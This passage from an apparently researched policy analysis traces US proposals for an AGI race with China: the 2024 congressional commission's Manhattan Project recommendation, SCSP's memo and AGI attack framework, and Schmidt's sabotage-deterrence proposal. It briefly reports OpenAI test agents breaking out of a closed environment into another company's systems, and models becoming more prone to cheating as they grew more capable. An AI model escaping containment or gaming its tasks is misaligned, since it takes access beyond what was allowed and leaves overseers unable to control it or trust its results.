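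Withers and colleagues called the Pentagon's urgency appropriate and did not ask it to slow down. They quoted its January 2026 strategy, in which the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is an explicit official willingness to take on risk for speed, although the strategy concerns putting AI into the armed forces, not reaching AGI first. Incidents outside the laboratory soon made loss of control a less theoretical concern. In one, described in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), OpenAI's test agents broke out of a closed environment and into another company's systems.

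### Chinese systems: the danger of obedience

CNAS's next study, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), examines the dangers of advanced Chinese AI and mostly concerns control by the wrong people. Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, sorts the risks into three domains, none of them devoted to loss of control: military, cyber and biological threats; censorship, surveillance and espionage; and economic dependence. The risks reach the United States either because the Chinese Communist Party uses the systems itself or because the systems, which are cheap and have downloadable weights, spread abroad.

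Remler grants that some of the risks come with any capable AI that lacks safeguards, but he attributes the most serious ones to the political system behind it. He examined the leading models of seven Chinese developers and concluded that they can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. He notes that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is evidence of weak safeguards, but because the problem is that the agents obey too readily, it provides little evidence about whether a Chinese AGI would escape its developers' control.

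His proposals are mostly for gathering information. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, the Energy Department would run classified tests, and allies would share findings every month. He also argues for measuring the absolute capabilities of Chinese systems, since a model that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if an American one is better. This weakens part of the case for racing, because staying ahead would not remove the threats he describes.

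### Is being first any protection?

The first state to build AGI gains an advantage only if it can control the system. If nobody can, that state is likely to be harmed early, because the system runs in its own data centers and perhaps its own military networks. The Federation of American Scientists argues that racing to superintelligence risks losing control of systems that endanger all parties, "whether they are in the race or not". Campaign groups go further. ControlAI told the White House in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) that superintelligence would threaten the country's existence "no matter who creates it". In its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, and presented it as a way to protect the power of the presidency.

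The argument assumes that hurry makes loss of control more likely. Withers and colleagues give reasonable support for this, arguing that companies fighting for market share find it hard to divert scarce staff and computing power to problems that may arise later. Their evidence that control will fail is weaker. Some models became more prone to cheating as they became more capable, but later models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable and misbehaved less.

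Even if racing adds to the danger, it could still be worth it to someone who fears a Chinese victory enough. To use invented numbers, suppose racing raises the chance that the United States builds AGI first from 60 to 80 percent, and the chance that the first AGI escapes control, whoever builds it, from 10 to 30 percent.

| Outcome | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| The United States has a controlled AGI first | 54% | 56% |
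| China has a controlled AGI first | 36% | 14% |
| The first AGI escapes control | 10% | 30% |

Racing hardly changes the chance of the outcome Americans want. It mostly makes a Chinese victory less likely and an uncontrolled system more likely, so the choice depends on which of those is worse. Racing would look much better if it reduced safety less. Nobody has good estimates of any of these figures.

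The argument also supports less than the campaigners want, because it is a better case for restraint by both countries than by the United States alone. If an uncontrolled system endangers everyone, a Chinese one would endanger Americans even if the United States had stopped.

Those who want the United States to lead reply that a country well ahead has time to be careful. Harris and colleagues relied on a version of this argument in 2024, when they proposed using export controls to slow others down and "the time gained" to build safeguards. A laboratory with an 18-month lead could spend a year on testing and still finish first. But somebody has to decide to use the lead this way, and Sullivan's 2022 formula set no point at which to start. The lead may also be too short. Remler reports that a Chinese model of February 2026 scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests,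 when those two models were less than three months old. American companies are also racing one another, so a firm that paused for safety would lose ground to American rivals before it lost any to China. The argument holds only if Washington can both keep a long lead and make American companies use it for safety.

A second reply is that a Chinese developer would be less careful. Drexel and Withers saw an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would begin in China, because the Communist Party is pushing AI hard, has handled past crises badly and censors news of accidents. Censorship is the strongest of these reasons, since engineers cannot learn from failures that no one is allowed to discuss. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a growing consensus in China on preparing for AI emergencies, and a national standards committee issued a response guide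 for generative AI in September 2025. Remler answers that Chinese rules on AI safety exist to protect the party's authority. He is right about much of their content, but a party that does not tolerate rival centers of power also has strong reasons to fear an AI it cannot control.

Counting accidents can't settle the comparison either. Most of the misbehavior that Western analysts cite involves American models, but American companies also publish more about their failures. And if Chinese developers are careless, an American victory helps only if Washington then stops them from finishing. Otherwise, China could complete an unsafe system a few months after the United States completed a safe one.

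## November 2024: a congressional commission calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On November 19, 2024, three days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, a congressional advisory commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. The 2021 commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had wanted the United States to compete in AI generally and had treated AGI as decades away.

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for American security. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose its 12 members. In the letter that opens USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), chairman Robin Cleveland and vice chair Reva Price described six hearings, 59 witnesses and a series of briefings, some classified. All 12 members voted for the report, but this is limited evidence of support for an AGI program because the vote covered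 nearly 800 pages and 32 recommendations at once. However, the members also agreed on the ten most important recommendations, and AGI was first on that list, just above a proposal to end duty-free entry for packages worth less than $800.

### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to create and fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. "Acquiring" can mean buying as well as building, and the commissioners seem to have meant buying. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

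The commission's definition of AGI sets two different thresholds. The first is systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is a strict version of the usual meaning. The second, in the same sentence, is that these systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. A system that matched a good professional in every field would meet only the first. The drafting may have been hasty, since MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the sentence with "usurp" where the commission's text now has "surpass".

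The commission openly called for the speed of a race but did not mention the added risk. Its recommendation contains no tests, no safeguards and no condition under which the program would slow down. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken granted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. His reply addresses who should own an AGI that can be controlled, but not the risk that nobody can control it.

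The commission then listed two actions. One was to give agencies "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding, to buy from leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and a company will hesitate to build a data center costing billions based on one year's order. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases at once, as the Pentagon does for submarines and some aircraft. The commission did not specify an amount, a deadline or an agency to run the program.

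The other action was to have the secretary of defense give AI items a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority. Ratings come from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that lets the government get goods it needs ahead of other customers. When an agency marks an order as rated, the supplier must generally accept it, fill it before unrated orders and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Most rated military orders carry the lower grade, DO. DX orders take priority over DO orders as well, and the Pentagon keeps DX for a few programs such as ballistic missile submarines. If Nvidia was due to ship 100,000 chips to cloud companies in March, and a contractor on the AGI program placed a DX order for 60,000 of them, Nvidia would have to fill the contractor's order first, leaving 40,000 for the cloud companies that month.

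The government still has to pay, and it cannot use a rating to confiscate anything. But the policy analyst Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the proposal came close to "command-and-control powers" over whatever the race required. In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, he listed what the government would get before other buyers: Nvidia's chips, computing time in existing data centers, the companies' models, the firms that prepare training data, and industrial transformers. The commission asked for the rating on "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" and set no limit. A rating that broad would also give AI chips the same priority as parts for nuclear submarines, and officials would have to decide case by case which came first.

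### The evidence that China was racing

Commissioner Jacob Helberg made the public case for the project on the day the report was released. Tong's Reuters story, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reports his argument that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power. "China is racing towards AGI," he said. As a modest example of how government could help, he suggested faster permits for data centers, because energy was holding back the training of large models. Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the Pentagon, so he had an interest in more federal spending on AI. He had also given an opening statement at the February 2024 hearing, recorded in USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National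 Security Competition* (2024), which the report's technology chapter drew on.

That chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), has plenty of evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI. In 2017, two months after a Google program beat China's best player at the board game Go, the government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. State-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion since 2014, and ministries aimed to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. Of almost 2,000 contracts the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, more than half of them for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance.

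Much of the same chapter describes China as behind. Chinese firms trailed by about five years in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and USCC's staff thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale using current technology. Alibaba's chairman had said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were at least two years behind American ones in AI. Censorship rules required developers to submit thousands of questions that their models would refuse to answer.

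None of this shows that China had a program to build AGI. Ball found the term "AGI" only in the report's recommendation, and guessed that some of its writers had inserted it as a trial balloon. The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed the same thing and concluded, more harshly, that the commission was calling for a militarized race on flimsy evidence. He pointed out that the 2017 plan set a target for the size of China's AI industry, which looks like ordinary industrial policy. He also compared Helberg's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although it turned out to have four and the United States had dozens.

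Lovely also caught technical mistakes. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes matter less than the missing evidence, since the chapter could still be right about Beijing despite them, but they suggest that few AI specialists checked the draft. In June 2026 the commission published a glossary, announced in USCC's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026), to help Congress with the technical terms.

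The 2017 plan is weak evidence for either side, because it predates the large language models that made AGI look near. The commissioners may have seen better evidence in classified briefings, but Kuiken's account suggests that he was not relying on any such evidence. He told Axios he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than expected.

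This is an argument for acting without evidence, and it has some historical support. In 1949, American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb around 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that same year, in August. DeepSeek's R1 model, released two months after the commission's report, also surprised many people in Washington. But the missile gap shows that assuming the worst can also be a serious mistake. Chinese officials could make the same assumption about the United States, which is how a security dilemma begins. The commission's first recommendation gave them far better grounds for believing that America was racing than the commission had offered about China.

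### A forecast and a memorandum

The idea of a government AGI project had reached Washington from Silicon Valley. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that spring, published an essay series called "Situational Awareness". He had earlier written an internal memo criticizing OpenAI's security. He based his argument on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently models use it. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, and models had steadily improved with it. If the trend held, he thought, AI could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, make a decade of progress in a year or less, and reach superintelligence before 2030.

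Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over at that point, because he thought no start-up could protect or control such a system. He forecast some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, probably as a partnership with the laboratories and cloud companies, much as the Pentagon works with aircraft makers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes the sequence he had in mind, in which frightening demonstrations or real accidents alert the security agencies, and ideas that now seem outrageous reach the president.

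The commission left out the two parts of Aschenbrenner's case that concern safety. He wanted the laboratories secured first, because a model gives no lead if rivals steal it. He also wanted a lead of a year or two, because a lead of only a month or two would leave no time to make a superintelligence safe. His forecast was still untested in December 2026, because the years he named had not begun.

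Official policy was different. On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that told agencies to keep the United States in the lead but set no goal of reaching AGI. It assumed that private companies would build the models. The government would help them get power and permits for data centers and visas for foreign experts, and would give them intelligence on threats. It would also test frontier models, the most capable at the time, to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with making nuclear and biological weapons. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to arrange voluntary tests of at least two such models within 180 days.

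Unlike the commission's report, the memorandum bound federal agencies. It was consistent with Sullivan's 2022 aim of the largest possible lead, and it covered both safety testing and speed. Less than four weeks later, the commission proposed adding a government buyer with first claim on the country's chips, but did not mention testing. Trump had won the election by then, so the proposal was addressed to a new Congress and a new president.

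### How well the 1940s comparison holds up

Kuiken defended the analogy by saying that the Manhattan Project, like the Apollo program, had been a set of contracts with industry. He was largely right. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. But the Army owned the plants, the material and the bombs, and was the only customer. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and sell them to the public. To copy the 1942 arrangement, the federal government would have to buy the companies out, take them over, or persuade them to hand over their best work and stop selling it to anyone else.

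In the 1940s, the government's main contribution was money. The atomic bomb cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, which no company would have spent. AI companies do not need the government's money. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers over four years. Ball asked what value the government would add. Only a government can supply faster permits, more electricity and better security, but it can do so without an AGI project. He also doubted that America would win a race run by governments. China could put all its chips in one place, beside a giant dam if need be, while American companies were still waiting for gigawatt sites.

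Secrecy is the weakest point of the comparison. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and hid its purpose from the public and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy.

An AGI project would start with far more of its work exposed to foreign intelligence than the Manhattan Project did. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI had written the State Department's study, spent 12 months investigating how a national superintelligence project might work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, former government hackers, data center builders and laboratory staff. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and wrote that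 "there is no lead for us to lose" until the laboratories are secure.

Intelligence professionals they interviewed described how a race might go wrong:

1. An American laboratory gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. Chinese spies see this and copy what they need to reproduce the work.
3. China quietly sabotages the laboratory so that it cannot finish.
4. Chinese companies finish the job with the stolen technology and the state's resources behind them.

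In that sequence American speed helps China, because the first step is what sets off the others.

According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the brothers warned that inexpensive attacks could disable today's best data centers for months, and that sites still under construction, including Stargate's, probably had the same weaknesses. Edouard Harris feared that dozens of sites would be impossible to upgrade to the required security. Many components come from China and could arrive already tampered with. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and moving their production to the United States would take years. The brothers did not think this was a reason to hold back, but a project that avoids delay by not waiting for secure parts may install Chinese surveillance equipment in its own data centers.

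Some of the study's claims are better supported than others. The brothers could point to public cases, such as a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, which show that China wants the technology and has obtained some of it. The study relies on unnamed sources for its stronger claims, that foreign states were regularly stealing finished models and that no leading laboratory had escaped. One former OpenAI researcher disagreed with part of the diagnosis. He thought the company fully understood the danger but would lose more by falling behind than through theft.

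The study also called for a project that would disrupt similar efforts by adversaries, using each new AI capability to gain more time. A rival could hardly distinguish such disruption from the start of an attack. Schmidt and two co-authors argued in March 2025 that an American Manhattan Project would invite sabotage.

Staffing poses a similar dilemma. According to figures cited by USCC, the share of the world's top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 65 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from less than 3 percent to 12 percent. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing puts pressure on people with family or money in China. Excluding Chinese nationals would deprive the project of many of its best people and might send them to work for China. The wartime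 project faced the same problem with European refugees and accepted them, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe as well as Fuchs. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the 1940s were talent and steady research funding, and that China is now applying them.

The two projects differ most in their end points. By 1940 physicists had a rough idea of how much uranium a bomb would need and why it would explode, and a test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that an atomic bomb worked. The commission could not define AGI consistently in one sentence, and no agreed test would show that anyone had reached it. Ball thought AI might be more like electricity, which no country "won", though no modern army can do without it. The 2021 commission had similarly denied that the AI competition had a finish line.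 Unlike a bomb, which does nothing until someone sets it off, an AGI that pursued the wrong goals could do harm before its owners decided to use it.

Supporters of the analogy should worry that the Manhattan Project outlasted its original purpose. It began as a race against a German bomb. Late in 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued. People find new reasons to continue large programs, and a project founded on fear of a Chinese AGI might well continue even after the United States discovered that there was none.

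### What became of the recommendation

Congress did not create the program. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, lawmakers were busy with a budget bill. Congress came closest in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee's job is to study where the technology is heading and what adversaries are doing, not to build anything. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first title concerns the governance of frontier AI.

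The phrase "Manhattan Project" caught on much more than the commission's proposal did. Trump invoked the project in a March 2025 letter to his science adviser, reprinted in the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan Project" that spring, when his department was offering federal land to companies for data centers. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes "a growing chorus of voices" in government and industry calling for one, including Wright's. Officials mostly used the phrase to mean a large and urgent national effort. The original Manhattan Project was a secret, government-owned program to build a single device, unlike private data centers on public land.

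On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Energy Department, which descends from the original project and still runs its laboratories, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers will use the platform to train AI models for science and to have AI agents plan and run experiments. The program is meant to use AI for research, and the order sets no goal of reaching AGI.

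| | Commission's proposal (2024) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get AGI first | Faster discoveries in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology |
| Who does the work | AI, cloud and data center companies | National laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | New funds, amount unstated | Whatever Congress appropriates; the order adds none |
| First test of success | None given | A working demonstration on one scientific problem within 270 days |

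The mission could still speed up AI, since better chips and cheaper power would help every developer. But a government can run the mission without believing that AGI is near or that the first country to build it wins.

AGI does not appear in any of the 28 recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The eighth is one sentence referring Congress to a classified annex on "advanced technology competition", so the commission may have dropped the Manhattan Project proposal or may have continued it in classified form.

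The commission later applied the same reasoning to quantum computing. It asked for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, warning that a "first-mover advantage could yield irreversible strategic consequences" because the winner could break the encryption that protects much of the world's data. It said it "presumes" that China is racing and is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken made the same argument in 2024, but this proposal is better because it has a date, three named uses, and a list of laboratories and training programs to fund. On AI, the commission wanted to keep the most advanced chips out of China and let Chinese customers rent access to them through the cloud, where an American company could watch for military use and cut off those customers.

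By the time USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18, 2026, Kuiken had become vice chair. The report has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to finished models. As summarized in Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the AI proposals among its 30 recommendations are defensive, and the summary mentions no AGI program. Chinese models with downloadable weights would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before being used in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity, memory or packaging that American AI needed. This export proposal is the closest to the DX rating proposed in 2024, but it would give American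 buyers priority over Chinese ones, whereas the rating would have given the government priority over all other buyers.

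## January 2025 onward: the Special Competitive Studies Project on winning and on deterrence

Seven weeks after the congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private institute, made a similar request to the incoming Trump administration. It wanted several such programs, and ways for the president to attack hostile AGI systems. Two months later its chairman, Eric Schmidt, publicly argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI. There is much less evidence that SCSP changed its position too.

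### Kissinger's old study group as a model

The commission on AI that Schmidt chaired closed in October 2021, when its mandate from Congress ended. Its staff had worked well together, and Henry Kissinger suggested a way to continue, according to AI Today (2025), SCSP's magazine. In the 1950s Kissinger had run Nelson Rockefeller's Special Studies Project, in which people from business, the military and universities wrote reports on the country's main problems. He proposed doing the same for AI and the threat from China. Schmidt agreed and brought his team, including the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, who became SCSP's chief executive. Bajraktari had earlier been chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term.

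The board came from both parties. TFiR's *Dr. Eric Schmidt Launches Special Competitive Studies Project* reported that it included Robert Work, who had been Schmidt's vice chair, Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser. SCSP has no formal power, but officials listen to it, and Jake Sullivan chose its 2022 summit to call for the largest possible lead over China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts Schmidt and SCSP among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

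SCSP was writing about victory before it took up AGI. It subtitled its May 2024 blueprint for technology policy "Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory". A commentary, *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, compared the blueprint with the essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published the following month and concluded that mainstream Washington had been moving in his direction before they appeared.

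### The memo to the transition team

SCSP wrote a set of memos for the new administration and promoted them in a podcast, *Memos to the President*. An interview with Schmidt came out on January 8, 2025, and the AGI episode followed two days later. The AGI memo is titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, and SCSP also put it online as *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*.

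SCSP defined AGI by levels, using a scale from researchers at Google DeepMind. On that scale, the chatbots of 2023 were at the lowest level of general AI. A system at the next level does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and one at the "virtuoso" level outperforms 99 percent of skilled adults. SCSP expected "the next level of AGI" during 2025, citing a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an article by Bajraktari. Because no single moment on such a scale marks the arrival of AGI, it is hard to say what winning would mean.

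The memo has better evidence of Chinese ambition than the congressional commission offered. It names two research institutes in Beijing that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. But SCSP relied on the institutes' own web pages and gave no budgets or results, so it is unclear whether they are part of a national race or are ordinary research centers. The memo also reports that private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times larger in the United States than in China, but that China generated about twice as much electricity in 2022.

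SCSP first recommended running several "moonshot" programs in parallel to acquire AGI systems for national security. The models, according to its podcast episode *AGI with PJ Maykish*, were the Apollo program, the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly. SCSP thought the country could afford several such programs because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". It did not estimate what any of them would cost, and its own pages on electricity, chips and data centers suggest that the hardware would be expensive.

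One program would put a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits come quickly and officials would have the system nearby. The president's AI czar would oversee the program and a general would lead it. A steering committee of well-known technologists would work for six months and report directly to the president. The committee was modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which backed early work on radar and the atomic bomb. For the longer term, a small team under the vice president would plan for the related contests in energy, networks, data centers and computing. The 2021 commission had also wanted a technology council under the vice president.

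SCSP proposed new funds that would fully cover the moonshots, along with AI for civilian agencies. It also proposed a national infrastructure bank that would offer low-interest loans, guarantee private loans and buy stakes in large AGI projects. A loan guarantee costs the government little if the borrower repays, so it can attract far more private money than a grant costing the same, but taxpayers cover the loss if the data centers turn out to be unneeded.

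The most unusual recommendation was an "AGI attack framework". The National Security Council would prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" any AGI system an enemy was using as a weapon against the United States. SCSP's examples were systems for biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and propaganda. Schmidt's institute was therefore considering sabotage before he proposed it as a form of deterrence, but it did not present these options as a deterrent. The options covered only systems already being used against the United States, although "delay" fits a system still under construction better than a finished one.

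SCSP also did not consider that China might draw up the same options. Beijing could easily regard an AGI cluster on an American base, under a general's command, as a weapon. Together, the memo's moonshots and attack framework would leave each country with a target that the other had reason to attack.

Nine further recommendations were defensive. SCSP wanted the officials who work to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to cover AGI too. The State Department had hired Gladstone AI to study a similar step. SCSP also asked for strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. It called for stronger action against theft of company secrets, research security in laboratories and universities, and mandatory cybersecurity standards. It wanted international cooperation, with joint research and common standards "to mitigate global risks", but did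 not name the partners or the risks.

The remaining three were mostly questions. SCSP told the administration to find "a simple position" on downloadable models that rivals could turn into weapons, to set rules for protecting model weights, and to settle "the nationalization issue", meaning which parts of AGI development belong to the government. It did not propose answers. Leaving the nationalization issue open is a serious omission, because nobody can design a moonshot without knowing who will own the result.

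### A century of dominance, and one use of the word "safe"

SCSP assumed a first-mover advantage and barely argued for it. It ends the memo by promising that the United States can "secure dominance for the next century". It relies mainly on a history in which America led one industrial age after another, but it makes an important error in attributing the first Industrial Revolution to the machine age and electrification. That revolution ran on steam and began in Britain, which had lost its industrial lead to the United States and Germany by about 1900.

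Schmidt made a better case in SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*. He said that once AI is very good at programming and mathematics, a company with 1,000 people programming AI could add a million artificial programmers and progress much faster. The first company or country to get there would have "a monopoly on innovation for some amount of time", though he said people could debate how long.

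The case for racing depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. In a hypothetical example, if both countries' systems double in ability every six months and China starts six months late, its systems will always have half the ability of American ones. If China steals the American model, the gap disappears at once. Schmidt's account suggests leads are short. After a trip to China with Kissinger, he judged the Chinese to be two years behind, and a year later he put the gap at six months. He took this as a reason to hurry, saying "It's crucial that we win".

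The memo has almost nothing on safety. The word "safety" does not appear, and "safe" appears once, where SCSP describes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as building "safe and controllable AGI systems". SCSP treated AGI as dangerous if an enemy used or stole it. The memo does not discuss loss of control, and its moonshots include no required safety tests or conditions for slowing down. Such a program could have included them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, published later in 2025, proposed seven safety features for a project under direct government control. Schmidt expressed more worry than appears in the memo, telling SCSP's audience that "our society is not ready for this".

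### March 2025: how far Schmidt moved

In March, Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed a government push for superhuman AI. They wrote that a Manhattan Project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance" (quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). They thought China might retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, and instead proposed deterrence by the threat of sabotage.

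That contradicts the January memo's call for "multiple Manhattan-styled programs", but it is a smaller change from what Schmidt himself had said that month. He had wanted "a national initiative around getting there", by which he meant a bargain in which private companies did most of the work and shared what they knew, and the government helped them get energy. He had said that winning meant being ahead of China rather than "breaking them".

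Schmidt had also come to believe, from his time around the military, that for deterrence to work, "you have to be able to win at offense". The March proposal applies much the same idea to AI. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay setting out the proposal, calls the credible threat of offense "likely the best defense" and includes "maintain strategic advantage" among its aims. Schmidt turned against a bid for AI supremacy but still wanted the United States to stay ahead.

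### What SCSP published afterwards

SCSP's later work shows no comparable shift. Schmidt remained chairman, and in October 2025 he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had their organizations create a task force on AI and work. Its purpose was "accelerating America's AI leadership", according to AIwire's *SCSP and NVIDIA Launch ‘Task Force on AI and the Future of* (2025). The newsletters SCSP (2025) sent that November covered fusion power, automated shipbuilding, Taiwan's energy supply and Chinese AI developers' problems. SCSP's year-end review, *The Algorithmic Edge*, and Bajraktari's (2026) interviews in *Memos to the President* returned to themes from January 2025.

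| Theme | January 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Beating China | "domination" and "dominance for the next century" | Summer 2025, Bajraktari in AI Today: "if we lose here, we will lose on everything" |
| Energy | Loans for AGI infrastructure; Schmidt's bargain with the companies | November 2025: interview with Energy Secretary Chris Wright on fusion |
| Chips | Strict controls on hardware designs | April 2026: Huang says the United States must lead in chips and every other layer of AI |
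| Large federal programs | Several moonshots | February 2026: interview on the Genesis Mission and the "pace-setting competition" with China |
| Military advantage | Options for attacking AGI systems | December 2025: a "new offset strategy" |

Chips are the least consistent of these themes. Huang also told Bajraktari that giving up a market the size of China might be counterproductive, which is hard to reconcile with the memo's policy of denying technology to adversaries. But he was a guest, and Nvidia sells the chips, so his view is not evidence that SCSP had changed its position.

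SCSP also wrote about offsetting an adversary's military advantages, which is different from the deterrence Schmidt proposed. In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025), Bajraktari defines an offset strategy as a "deliberate, long-term competitive approach" to counteracting an adversary's advantages, such as larger numbers. The United States offset the Soviet army with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision weapons from the 1970s. SCSP's new version relies on dense networks of sensors, AI that processes information faster than the enemy can, and autonomous weapons. Any deterrent effect on China would come from better American forces, and the strategy includes no restraint in building AI.

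SCSP shifted its emphasis from acquiring AGI to putting AI to use, without giving up the aim of winning. It still offered a course on AGI and national security in 2025 and wrote of intelligence work "as we approach AGI". But by late October 2026, its home page did not mention AGI. The page promoted commissions on robotics and quantum technology and a report subtitled "How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race", which is about getting AI widely used. SCSP's stated mission was to ensure that America could "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030".

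No known SCSP report, testimony or event adopts or rejects the March proposal. One may exist, because the institute publishes often, including a dozen newsletters in 18 days that November. On the available record, Schmidt moved toward deterrence, while his institute kept arguing for American leadership much as before.

### Possible reasons

SCSP has not announced or explained a change of position. Schmidt and his two co-authors explained theirs by arguing that a rival would act to stop an American bid for supremacy. Because he wrote the paper with others, including the director of an AI safety center, it may not match his own views on every point.

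A shrinking lead is the more plausible cause of the move, because a country only six months ahead cannot count on a lasting monopoly. Schmidt had the figures for that argument in January but did not make it. Faster AI progress is not enough to explain the move, because both Schmidt and SCSP used forecasts of it to argue for going faster. In January, for example, Schmidt reported that people expected "super programmers" within a year or two.

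The March proposal relies on a threat of sabotage, which is credible only if data centers are vulnerable to it. In December 2025, SCSP itself predicted "more sophisticated attacks on AI infrastructure" and proposed "defense in depth", several layers of protection for national security AI. If both countries protected their AI projects that well, deterrence by sabotage would weaken.

On this evidence, talks with Chinese counterparts poorly explain any change in SCSP's views. SCSP does not credit such talks, and Schmidt cited his trip to China with Kissinger to show how fast the Chinese were catching up.

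The change of administration may explain why SCSP stopped promoting moonshots, though SCSP has not said so. In January 2025 it complained that Biden had favored "pilot programs" over them. Ten months later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and by February 2026 Bajraktari was interviewing Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, about the mission. It does not aim at AGI, but it gave SCSP a large federal AI program to support.

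## February 2025: RAND sets out five national security problems

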